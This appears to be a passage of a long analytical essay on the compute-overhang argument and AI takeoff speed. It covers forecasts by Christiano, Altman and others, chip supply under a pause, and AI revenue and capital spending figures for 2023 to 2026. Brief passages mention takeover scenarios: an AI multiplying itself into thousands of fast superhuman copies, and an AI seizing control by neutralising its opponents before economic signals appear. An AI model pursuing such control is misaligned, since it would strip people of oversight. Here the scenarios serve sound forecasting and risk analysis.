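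With costs of this kind, an investor who foresees a need for ten times as much hardware can spread the purchases over several years and pay much less than one who waits for proof and then buys everything at once. Early buying also enlarges the stock of hardware. Because the cost depends on growth relative to that stock, the industry can then add more chips in a year at the same premium. This advantage fades if buying stops. In GATE, hardware wears out or becomes obsolete at 30% a year, so little more than a fifth of the stock would remain after five years without purchases. An early boom followed by a slump could therefore reopen much of the headroom.

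Doubt has the opposite effect, because it gives investors a reason to wait. GATE's planner can be unsure whether automation will continue or stall at a certain level. The possible futures look identical until AI reaches that level, so the planner can't learn from the automation of 10% of tasks whether 30% is the limit. The doubt disappears only when AI passes 30%, and a rational investor may then raise spending suddenly. The effect is modest in Potlogea and Ho's simulation, where doubt and the undervaluing of research together lower initial investment from 24% of output to 15%. Removing both would therefore raise it by about 60%, far less than a thousandfold. But their planner starts with even odds of full automation. Investors who thought it very unlikely would invest less at first and increase their spending more when the evidence came.

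Construction adds a delay that money can't easily remove. GATE cites a study by VerWey of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. Davidson's median transition takes about three years, which leaves time for one round of new factories to open and contribute, but hardly for two. If investors react only when AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, most of their new chips will arrive in the second half of the transition or after it.

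The same limit applies to the illustrative jump, in which compute increases a thousandfold on the first day. The whole transition takes 1.7 years, so a factory begun on that day would start production at about the time AI could do everything. The extra compute would have to come from existing chips used for other work, such as serving customers, running experiments or training smaller models. Neither GATE's adjustment costs nor the delays in building factories prevent a company from moving those chips to one large training run.

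## 2023 to 2025: the argument as a reason to build AI sooner

Christiano first stated the argument in 2018 as a prediction about what investors will do, not as advice. But for about a decade, some people worried about AI's dangers have used similar reasoning to suggest that AI developers might make the world safer by hurrying, if using more compute early prevents a jump at the end.

### Altman's safest quadrant

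The best-known version appears in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI's chief executive published in February 2023 (Altman, 2023). Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late (short or long timelines) and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier, and also to make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would leave more time to work on safety and adapt. He also suggested that the leading developers might later agree to limit how fast they increase the compute for new models.

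Altman thanked Christiano for reviewing a draft but used "takeoff" in a sense closer to Bostrom's, to mean the period that begins with the first AGI.

Altman didn't explain why an earlier AGI would mean a smaller overhang, and readers disagreed about what he meant. One objected that developers could still spend much more, so an AGI built within a few years would arrive while the overhang was large. Another thought he was talking about hardware, which after a ten-year delay might be good enough to run AGI on a small cluster or even a laptop. If the computation each dollar buys grew 1.37-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would be about 23 times greater after ten years. Developers could have gained roughly as much in 2023 by raising spending on a training run from GPT-4's $40 million to $1 billion.

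The size of the overhang an early AGI leaves depends on why it is early. If AGI needs less compute than people expected, it comes soon and leaves a lot of money unspent. If it comes soon because developers spent more, as Altman's claim requires, they have less room left to increase spending.

### What the advice adds to the forecast

In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz (2023) tried to give the strongest version of OpenAI's case, although neither worked there or fully accepted it. They conceded that a slow takeoff after long timelines would be safer still, but argued that a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer AGI takes, partly because more companies will be competing and partly because the overhang may grow. New computing technology, a sudden increase in available capital or the end of a moratorium could cause compute to jump.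 The leading developer might therefore do well to use up the whole overhang now, even if that brings AGI sooner.

The original argument implies that capital won't increase suddenly. If investors respond fully to AI's value, they will use up the headroom without encouragement, so a developer who deliberately hurries changes little. The advice to hurry is most useful if investors respond slowly, but in that case the second premise is partly false and the forecast is least reliable.

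The step from "investment will use up the overhang" to "investing now is safer" also needs several premises that the forecast doesn't:

1. Spending more now leaves less compute to add later.
2. A shortage of compute would actually slow the final stage, so that better algorithms can't easily make up for it.
3. Time near the end is worth enough more than time now to make up for the time lost.
4. People can use that time to make AI safe.

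Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, put rough numbers on the first and third. He considered work on agents, systems that carry out a task by having a language model take one step after another. Speeding up AI by one day through better agents would, he guessed, give back half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now. If *r* is the number of days returned and *v* is the value of a later day relative to a present one, then

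net gain from hurrying by one day = *v* × *r* − 1

The gain is exactly zero under Christiano's best guesses. It varies from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days across his range for *r*.

The value of *r* depends on what developers speed up. It averages zero across all kinds of progress, because moving everything forward by a day brings AGI a day closer. Christiano expected *r* to be positive for software and for areas with little investment, which can easily expand later, but "well below 0" for more or better compute. If *r* were −0.5, hurrying by one day would lose the equivalent of two days.

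Christiano argued that if AI companies buy every available chip, they can train bigger models next year, but the next increase has to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to produce more chips, and the one after that for new factories. Buying chips early therefore slows later growth, while making more chips speeds it up.

Christiano did not reach Altman's conclusion. He thought the world would probably have been safer if people had trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million on worse computers, because further scaling would have become prohibitively expensive. But he thought increasing investment in 2023 was harmful, though much less than one might expect. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) was harsher. It called the wish to avoid overhangs a dangerous argument for advancing AI and said a merely plausible case was not enough. These disagreements are about the advice, since all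 of these positions are compatible with capital flowing into AI early.

### Less unspent money, more unused software

The second added premise does not hold in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, which treats capability as the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level. If more of that level comes from spending, less has to come from better software, so more software improvements remain for AI to discover during takeoff.

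Suppose that AGI requires six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and that money and software could each eventually supply five. Developers who get four from money need only two from software, which leaves one order of magnitude of spending and three of software. Developers who get two from money and four from software leave three of spending and one of software. Four orders of magnitude remain in both cases, but AI researchers may be able to find better algorithms faster than people can build data centres.

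In the model, using up the investment overhang three times as fast before takeoff raises the peak speed of takeoff from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. The increase is much larger, from 24 to 52, when the model accounts for a bigger training cluster being able to run more AI researchers as soon as training ends. These figures are only illustrative, and some of the model's parameters are arbitrary, according to the post. If spending would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway, investing early doesn't change the peak speed, and it gives people more time to study capable systems.

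In the model, early spending reduces the spending overhang, but unused software is the larger source of sudden progress. This counts against the advice to build AI sooner.

### Altman's chip factories

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely (2024) predicted that Altman would not raise that much, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Lovely argued that the plan would enlarge the overhang that Altman had given as a reason to hurry. A commenter quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the plan invalidated OpenAI's whole justification for its strategy.

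The objection is strong against the advice because the first added premise assumes that early buyers use up a fixed stock of chips, when their spending also increases the supply. Suppose the largest training run uses 1% of the world's AI chips. If its developer buys enough existing chips to reach 10%, the run can grow only another tenfold. If new factories double the world's stock and the run's share stays at 1%, it can still grow a hundredfold, to twice the size that was possible before. A new algorithm could also run on twice as many chips.

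A commenter on the illustrative model also argued for spending early, reasoning that the overhang depends on the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest training run and doubles every couple of years as chip production grows. Raising that fraction quickly gives the overhang less time to grow. This supports larger training runs, but not more chip factories.

The objection does not refute the original premises. If investment responds to AI's value, a rush to build factories is to be expected, and it raises spending, which leaves less room for a further jump in spending. But the forecast is then less reassuring than it seems, because responsive investment can leave the world with a very large number of chips when transformative AI arrives.

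One reader of Lovely's essay replied that the plan would make a slow takeoff more likely. Christiano had expected spending in the trillions before AGI, and heavy investment means AI has large economic effects earlier. The first AGI would then enter a world that already used powerful AI everywhere, so it would have less of an advantage. If those effects are large enough, takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

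But in Christiano's forecast, AI attracts trillions of dollars of investment because it is valuable early on, and raising the money by other means doesn't guarantee that value. The reply also changes the meaning of takeoff. Large effects before AGI can make the transition slow in Christiano's sense even if extra chips speed up the period after AGI, which Altman wanted to slow down.

Another participant pointed out that some things that bring AGI closer cannot slow takeoff. If a century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive the next day, and takeoff would be extremely fast. Something has to remain scarce to slow the final stage, so anyone who thinks chips are the scarce input should not want more of them.

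A third reader, who worked on AI chips, compared the plan with a world that ignores AI for 20 years while computing gets 256 times cheaper. Computing that cost $7 trillion at the start would then cost about $27 billion, and somebody could build an enormous system almost casually. Chips that go straight into AI clusters at least let developers discover problems as they scale up. But this reader, too, accepted that Altman's plan would make takeoff somewhat faster.

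### What a pause does to chip supply

A temporary cap on training runs can leave behind an overhang, which is also an argument against pausing AI development. This argument assumes that hardware keeps improving during the pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023, objects that hardware would improve more slowly because a pause would reduce demand for chips, and so investment in designing and producing them. A pause would also reduce research on algorithms and the number of people entering the field.

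A commenter replied with an estimate for a three-year pause. Three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would give a 64-fold gain, and better algorithms would give at least another 64-fold. If developers were also willing to spend twice as much each year, the first run after the pause could use about 32,000 times more effective compute.

Epoch AI's growth rates give a much smaller jump of about 550-fold, because over three years hardware would improve about 2.6-fold and algorithms 27-fold, with the same eightfold rise in spending. Without a pause, effective compute would grow more than 3,000-fold in those three years, so the worry about a pause is that the growth comes all at once.

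Even the 550-fold figure holds only if a pause doesn't slow progress in hardware or algorithms. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* takes the 2023 chip shortage as evidence that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, and would be more cautious if their largest customers stopped growing. The commenter replied that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games, and that people would keep buying chips to run existing AI models.

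How much chip supply slows therefore depends on what the pause covers and how long it lasts. A cap on the largest training runs leaves AI companies free to earn money from existing models, and factories already under construction will probably open anyway. A long, broad ban would have a larger effect. Suppose the stock of AI chips would double every year without a pause, growing eightfold over three years. If the pause made it double every two years instead, it would grow only 2.8-fold over the same period.

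AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for past overhangs in several hundred graphs of technical progress. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963 and then rose very quickly for two years after cars began to use jet engines. Fast cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the engines had improved without demand from them. AI, by contrast, is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. The lack of examples is weak evidence, though, because governments rarely lift a ban completely, which leaves few good tests.

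Lost revenue and lost experience would also limit any catch-up. AI Impacts notes that a very large training run goes better if the developer has done one a tenth of the size a year earlier.

This objection to the case against pausing relies on the second premise. If investors fund chips because AI is valuable, they should fund fewer when the law stops developers from using them. If investment does respond this way, a pause should leave a smaller overhang than it would if hardware followed a fixed trend.

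### Yudkowsky and Soares on racing

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answered the case for racing in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025), part of an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe that case as the hope that the smartest AIs will always need a large share of the world's computers, so that no breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of fast copies.

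They reply that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needs much of the world's hardware might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and soon afterwards there could be a thousand AIs that are smarter than people and think thousands of times faster. They see plenty of room for such gains, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. When training ends, a large amount of hardware may also become available to run copies of the AI.

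Both points undermine the advice, since using up the money would not prevent a sudden change, but neither contradicts the three premises. Even if investors respond early and spending is close to its ceiling, an AI could still find a better algorithm, or a developer could finish a training run. A threshold would threaten the first premise only if AI earned little before reaching it, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim here.

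They also point to Altman's rush to build more computing hardware as proof that his reason for hurrying was an excuse. The rush is evidence about his motives, but the argument could still be right even if he didn't believe it.

Their other objection would apply even without thresholds. Developers grow AIs through training and don't know how to make them reliably care about what people want, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that growing more AIs as early as possible does not solve that problem. This objection directly disputes the fourth added premise, the part of the case that Hadshar and Lintz, who had no technical expertise in alignment, had said they understood least.

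## 2023 to 2026: whether AI earned money before it was transformative

By 2023 general AI systems had begun to earn substantial revenue, and Christiano proposed testing the first premise by how much they earn before AI becomes powerful enough to double world output every year. If takeoff is slow, they should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year by then, and automating the rest of the economy will look like a continuation of the trend. If takeoff is fast, they should earn less, but nobody who expected a fast takeoff had said how much less. Christiano supposed it could be anything from $10 million, roughly what a team of ten might earn, to $10 trillion, just below the slow-takeoff estimate.

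### Counting orders of magnitude

That range covers six orders of magnitude. Christiano spread the probability evenly over them (a log-uniform distribution), so a fast takeoff is as likely to begin when AI earns between $10 million and $100 million a year as when it earns between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

Revenue of $1 billion is two orders of magnitude above the bottom. If AI earns that much and explosive growth has not begun, a third of the probability is used up. People who expect a slow takeoff were certain to see AI pass $1 billion, while on the fast view the chance was only two thirds, so the observation favours slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion two thirds of the probability is gone and the factor is 3. In general, with revenue in dollars a year,

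factor in favour of slow takeoff = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ revenue)

Someone who starts with even odds multiplies them by this factor, so $100 billion would make them 75% confident in a slow takeoff.

Christiano guessed that general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. He thought the technology of the time could earn between $10 billion and $100 billion a year without further progress or any change in regulation.

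Christiano accepted the objection that no revenue figure could count in favour of a fast takeoff until one happens. If Alice predicts that the world will end on a certain date, and Bob predicts that it will end at some random time before then, every uneventful day makes Bob's prediction less likely. Christiano was frustrated that people who expected a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky in particular, did not acknowledge that they were in Bob's position.

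### Byrnes's objections

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that he was not in Bob's position. He expected a fast takeoff, meaning less than two years between widespread knowledge of how AGI algorithms work and an explosive transition. But he didn't think large language models were an early form of AGI, so his view of takeoff implied nothing about what they would earn. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used on its own to predict the half-life of tritium. Physicists use other knowledge for that, and this isn't a flaw in the law.

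Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about what happens before AGI. If other AI systems transform the world first, takeoff is slow, and AGI in Byrnes's sense is no longer the main worry. He inferred that Byrnes must expect these systems to have an impact of less than about $10 trillion a year. Byrnes agreed that he expected a plateau, perhaps at the level of the internet, cars or the printing press. Christiano asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

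Byrnes's second objection was that AI was always going to earn a billion dollars. The translation industry alone takes in about $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. He argued that if a theory makes one obvious prediction and one controversial one (an AI industry worth over $100 trillion), it deserves no credit when the obvious one comes true. He was mostly surprised that the 2023 figure was so low. He accepted that anyone who had not expected language models to become so capable should change their mind, but thought the revenue was no further evidence once they had.

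Christiano did not find it obvious in advance that a system trained to imitate human text could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. He argued that revenue and investment were almost certain to rise rapidly if deep learning was going to be transformative, and had perhaps a 25% chance of doing so otherwise. He had raised his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world from 25% to 50%.

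Starting the range at $1 billion instead of $10 million accommodates Byrnes's second objection. The first is harder to accommodate, because if the plateau is certain to lie between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, no revenue below $1 trillion is evidence of anything. But Byrnes's view doesn't undermine the first premise, since he expected AI to earn a great deal.

### Revenue at the end of 2026

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing give the best public figures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) describes a later filing that gives a run rate of about $81 billion a year. A run rate scales a short period's revenue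 up to twelve months, so a fast-growing company's run rate is higher than its actual revenue over the past year. According to the research firm Sacra, customers who spent at least $100,000 accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74%, of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, which implies a total of about $35 billion.

OpenAI is privately held, and its figures come from leaks. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue run rate at roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations.

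Together the two companies earn about $131 billion a year. The industry's total is higher, since this leaves out Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. Starting from Christiano's guess for 2023, revenue has grown four- to fivefold a year. His forecast of $10 billion within two or three years was much too low, since Anthropic alone took in more than that between April and June 2026.

On Christiano's scale, $131 billion accounts for 69% of the probability and favours slow takeoff by a factor of 3.2. The table shows how much this depends on the range assumed for a fast takeoff. The second row uses a higher ceiling Christiano offered as a more generous alternative, because he thought a fast takeoff would not strictly be refuted until AI earned about $100 trillion a year. The last two rows correspond to Byrnes's objections.

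| Revenue at which a fast takeoff could begin | Factor at $1 billion | Factor at $131 billion | Factor at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3.2 | 6 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 2.1 | 4 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A factor of two or three is modest evidence, and a 130-fold rise in revenue since 2023 has only about doubled the factor. Most of the test is still to come, because the factor grows fastest near the top of the range.

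The choice of range matters far more than the quality of the revenue data. Christiano had warned that revenue is sensitive to accounting, such as whether a transaction takes place within a company or between two, and suggested that cost might be a more robust measure. OpenAI's annualized revenue, for example, was earlier reported as about $70 billion, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that it was $50 billion. Using the higher figure would only raise the factor from 3.2 to 3.3. Counting no revenue except the $35 billion that Anthropic actually received in a year would lower it to about 2.5.

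### Profit and value to customers

Revenue shows that customers will pay for AI, but investors want to know whether that revenue will exceed the cost of building and running it. The two companies differ a lot on this.

Anthropic nearly breaks even on its operations. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, which left an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan reports that the company blames the loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which costs much more than compute from its multi-year deals. Sacra puts the operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 at $1.26 billion. The net loss for the same period was $104 billion, on revenue of $33.2 billion. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of that net loss to an accounting adjustment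 related to financing agreements, which is weak evidence about whether the product pays for itself.

OpenAI is much further from profit. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the last quarter. At a run rate of $50 billion, the company brings in $12.5 billion a quarter, so it spends roughly two dollars for every dollar of revenue. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year.

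Jones and Yudkowsky had both worried that competition would leave AI companies with little of the value they create. Anthropic's accounts contain a small sign of this. Lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have without the price cuts. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%, though Nolan attributes this largely to the expensive compute.

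Christiano's halving rule requires an earlier, cheaper project to repay its cost before a better one displaces it. Anthropic's results come close to meeting this requirement, even while it pays for its next models, but OpenAI's do not, and its investors are relying on later profits. The first premise holds in both cases because investors can respond to the promise of AI as well as to current earnings, though they can more easily misjudge that promise.

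What customers gain from AI can be quite different from what they pay. Anthropic's price cuts, for instance, lowered its revenue without making its models less useful. The blog essay *The Jagged Boom* predicts that many of the most important gains will be time saved, pain avoided and risks reduced, and that people's welfare will therefore grow faster than the economy. No measurements support this forecast yet. These gains are also weaker support for the investment argument than revenue is, because an AI company can't buy chips with the time its customers save. Revenue can also exceed the benefit if companies are buying AI mainly to try it out.

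### Why world output hardly shows it

AI has not had a discernible effect on world output, which is unsurprising because the $131 billion in revenue is only 0.13% of gross world product. At 3% annual growth, the world economy adds that much in a little over two weeks.

Sales also don't translate directly into GDP, which counts the value of final goods and services. When a bank buys AI to process loans, the purchase is one of the bank's costs, and it raises GDP only if the bank produces more or better services as a result, which can take years. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt note that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly restructuring, and that such a technology may even reduce output and productivity at first. Weak productivity figures in the first years of a new technology are therefore poor evidence that it is useless.

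A long reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, worked out how fast AI has to grow for its effect on GDP to come so late. If AI is a perfect substitute for human work, world output is the sum of what people and AI produce. If AI output also triples every year, the economy first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100% of human output, and human output grew as well, so the economy had already doubled. Takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's definition if AI output grows more slowly than roughly tripling every year, and fast if it grows faster.

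A follow-up in the same discussion conceded the point, at least for slower growth. It described a path on which AI's value doubles every year from about $9 billion and world output first doubles within a year in about 2033, and agreed that this was plausible and basically fitted the definition of a slow takeoff. (The arithmetic is a little loose, because a sector that only doubles every year can't make the whole economy double unless everything else does too.)

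The next table starts from today's $131 billion and triples it every year. For simplicity, it holds the rest of the economy at $100 trillion and treats all AI revenue as additional output.

| Years from the end of 2026 | AI revenue ($ trillion) | Growth in world output due to AI that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 19% |
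| 6 | 95 | 48% |

For the first two years, a statistician could easily mistake AI's contribution for ordinary variation in growth. By the fourth, nobody could miss it.

Revenue has more than tripled each year since 2023. If it keeps quadrupling annually, it will reach about $50 trillion just before the economy doubles within one year, without a four-year doubling first. The revenue test would then favour slow takeoff, even though the same events would count as fast takeoff under the GDP-based definition.

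The reply gives several reasons why the real transition may be slower than the model implies. People and AI are more productive together than the sum suggests, and AI research needs computers and experiments as well as labour. Investment may also be growing more slowly by the time transformative AI arrives, because it will already be so large. However, the transition may be faster if AI is used mostly for AI research, where its effects would compound before spreading to other industries. The reply raises Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff, in the GDP sense, from his original 30% to 40–50%, but almost all of the increase is in cases close to the boundary. His probability for truly abrupt scenarios had fallen below 10%.

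### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that forecasters should stop using GDP for this purpose because what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return both result from more capable AI, but they may depend on different capabilities and take different amounts of time to follow. An AI trying to take control only has to neutralise its opponents, which could be much faster than spreading a new technology through the world economy.

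His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and in his view the point of no return had already passed for much of the world. The industrial revolution is usually said to have begun around 1760, and world output didn't start growing quickly until around 1850.

Christiano disputed the precedent, and a commenter on the post questioned how flat growth was before industrialisation. Growth of 0.14% a year doubles output in 500 years. If output had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have risen about 4,000-fold, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. So even 0.14% a year, which seems negligible today, would have been a marked acceleration if it lasted for centuries.

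Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. He thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy one and get economic effects from it in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. He called his own arguments inconclusive and claimed only that GDP is loosely connected to the point of no return.

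He preferred to define a slow takeoff by the state of the world before the point of no return, including whether there have been warning shots, whether people are aware of the risk and whether many actors have powerful AI. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* reaches a similar conclusion from the 2021 objection that regulators will keep AI out of industries such as housing and medicine. It proposes a separate term for a world with very strong AI tools that don't make everybody rich.

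These criticisms only slightly weaken the first premise, because investors can see $17 billion in quarterly sales whatever the GDP figures show. The criticisms weaken the forecast of a slow takeoff more, because AI could attract capital for years and still reach the point of no return before it had changed the wider economy much.

### How far revenue still has to go

The low end of the revenue range that a slow takeoff requires is about $10 trillion a year, 76 times what Anthropic and OpenAI now earn together. Their combined revenue would reach that level in a little over six years if it doubled every year, or in about four if it tripled. If it grew by 47% every quarter, as Anthropic's revenue did in the third quarter, it would take less than three years.

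None of these rates is safe to extrapolate. Anthropic's revenue had grown by 144% in the quarter before that, and the company warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). OpenAI's revenue rose by half between the second and third quarters and then stopped growing.

The date of transformative AI matters as much as the growth rate. If it arrives at the end of 2028 and revenue triples every year until then, AI will be earning about $1.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the minimum the slow view predicts. That prediction would have failed, even though AI had been earning large sums for years. Christiano had recognised that the most realistic way to expect a fast takeoff, without making any claim about existing systems, is to expect AGI so soon that other AI has no time to become large.

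According to the reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, the answer depends strongly on how one counts speculative investments in AGI if revenue reaches only tens or hundreds of billions of dollars before AI is transformative. Those investments were then worth a total in the low hundreds of billions, by the reply's estimate. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, investors valued that one company at $1.5 trillion, more than 40 times its revenue over the year to September.

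## 2023 to 2026: how far spending rose and how far it could still jump

The largest technology firms now spend more on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in three months than they did in all of 2023. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion for July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four firms plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in all of 2026.

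Some of this spending pays for warehouses, delivery vans and ordinary servers. The table uses estimates from Introl (2026), a data-centre services company, of the share of the five largest firms' spending that goes to AI. The 2026 row uses the midpoint of the range that four of these firms have announced and leaves out the fifth, Oracle. The last two columns assume a US GDP of $30 trillion and a gross world product of $100 trillion in every year.

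| Year | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | AI share | AI spending ($ billion) | Share of US GDP | Share of gross world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 142 | 20% | 28 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 2023 | 157 | 35% | 55 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | 256 | 55% | 141 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 2025 | 443 | 70% | 310 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 2026 | 730 | 75% | 548 | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The AI shares are the least reliable part of the table because companies don't publish them. For 2026, however, Silicon Canals reports that the research firm CreditSights separately estimated a share that is also 75%. If the early shares are roughly right, AI spending almost doubled in 2023 while total spending rose only 11%, so the firms first paid for AI largely by cutting other investment.

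Epoch AI calculates from regulatory filings that the five firms' total capital expenditure grew 72% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. AI spending in the table grew faster, 2.1-fold a year, because AI's share of the total also rose. Both rates are well below the fourfold annual rise that Christiano's halving rule allows.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI capital expenditure across the whole industry will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of gross world product and 3% of US GDP. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the five firms own 71% of the world's AI compute. Dividing their $548 billion by that share gives about $770 billion for the whole industry, so the $1 trillion figure may be somewhat high.

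The rise surprised professional forecasters. Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the research firm Dell'Oro expected the world's data-centre spending to pass $1 trillion that year. A year earlier, Dell'Oro had not expected this until 2029. S&P Global (2026) notes that in 2021 S&P 500 companies held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital goods in a year, about three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. They have since spent much of that cash, partly on data centres, which leaves less of the kind of unspent money that worried Jones in 2020.

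### Christiano's markers five years later

In 2021, Christiano expected Google to eventually spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Google plans capital expenditure of $195–205 billion in 2026, about double the previous year's, and Fitzgerald reports that it has committed to a further $924 billion of future purchases. Google's spending has only just reached the level Christiano expected, and much of it has little to do with automating research. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI, and its AI laboratory DeepMind shares the rest with uses such as recommending videos.

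Christiano also expected semiconductor manufacturing to expand massively. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, but much of that growth came from existing factories. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* explains that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, until recently used its most advanced production lines mostly for mobile phones. AI chips now take up about half of that capacity. TSMC's capital expenditure over the last five years was $150 billion, less than Amazon spends in six months at its current rate. The expansion Christiano described has therefore hardly begun in chip factories.

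Buyers are bidding up the prices of some inputs. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Memory grew from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though this may be partly because newer chips contain more memory. Electricity prices are a less useful marker because power is a small part of the total cost. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so its owner could pay several times the usual rate for power without changing the plan much.

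The marker about speculative valuations fits the AI developers better than the firms that build the data centres. Investors value Anthropic at about 18 times its revenue run rate, but S&P Global finds that the big data centre spenders look cheaper relative to earnings than the rest of the index. The resulting flow of money is about 1% of gross world product, which is hard to call a significant fraction.

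Yudkowsky's threshold was $50 billion of spending on particular AGI projects. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company will spend the same amount on compute in 2026, though part of that will go to serving customers rather than to an AGI project.

The world of 2026 meets Christiano's markers only in part. The markers describe a world close to transformative AI, so this is unsurprising if transformative AI is still some years away. If it arrives in 2027, he was wrong about how much people would spend beforehand.

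### Revenue, expectation and rivalry

Rising investment supports premise 2 only if the value of AI, or a reasonable expectation of it, is what makes companies invest.

Most large firms at first waited for evidence of demand. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, but only Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, raised its total spending quickly, by 45% that year. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* recounts that Meta and Amazon's cloud division both spent less in 2023 than the year before, and that Google took more than a year to speed up its building programme. A delay of about a year is short compared with the years between GPT-3 and its successor.

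Since then, investment has far exceeded AI revenue. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $131 billion a year, would pay for less than a quarter of the four firms' AI spending. Most of the money came from the firms' older businesses, such as advertising, retail and cloud computing, which generated $580 billion of operating cash flow in 2025.

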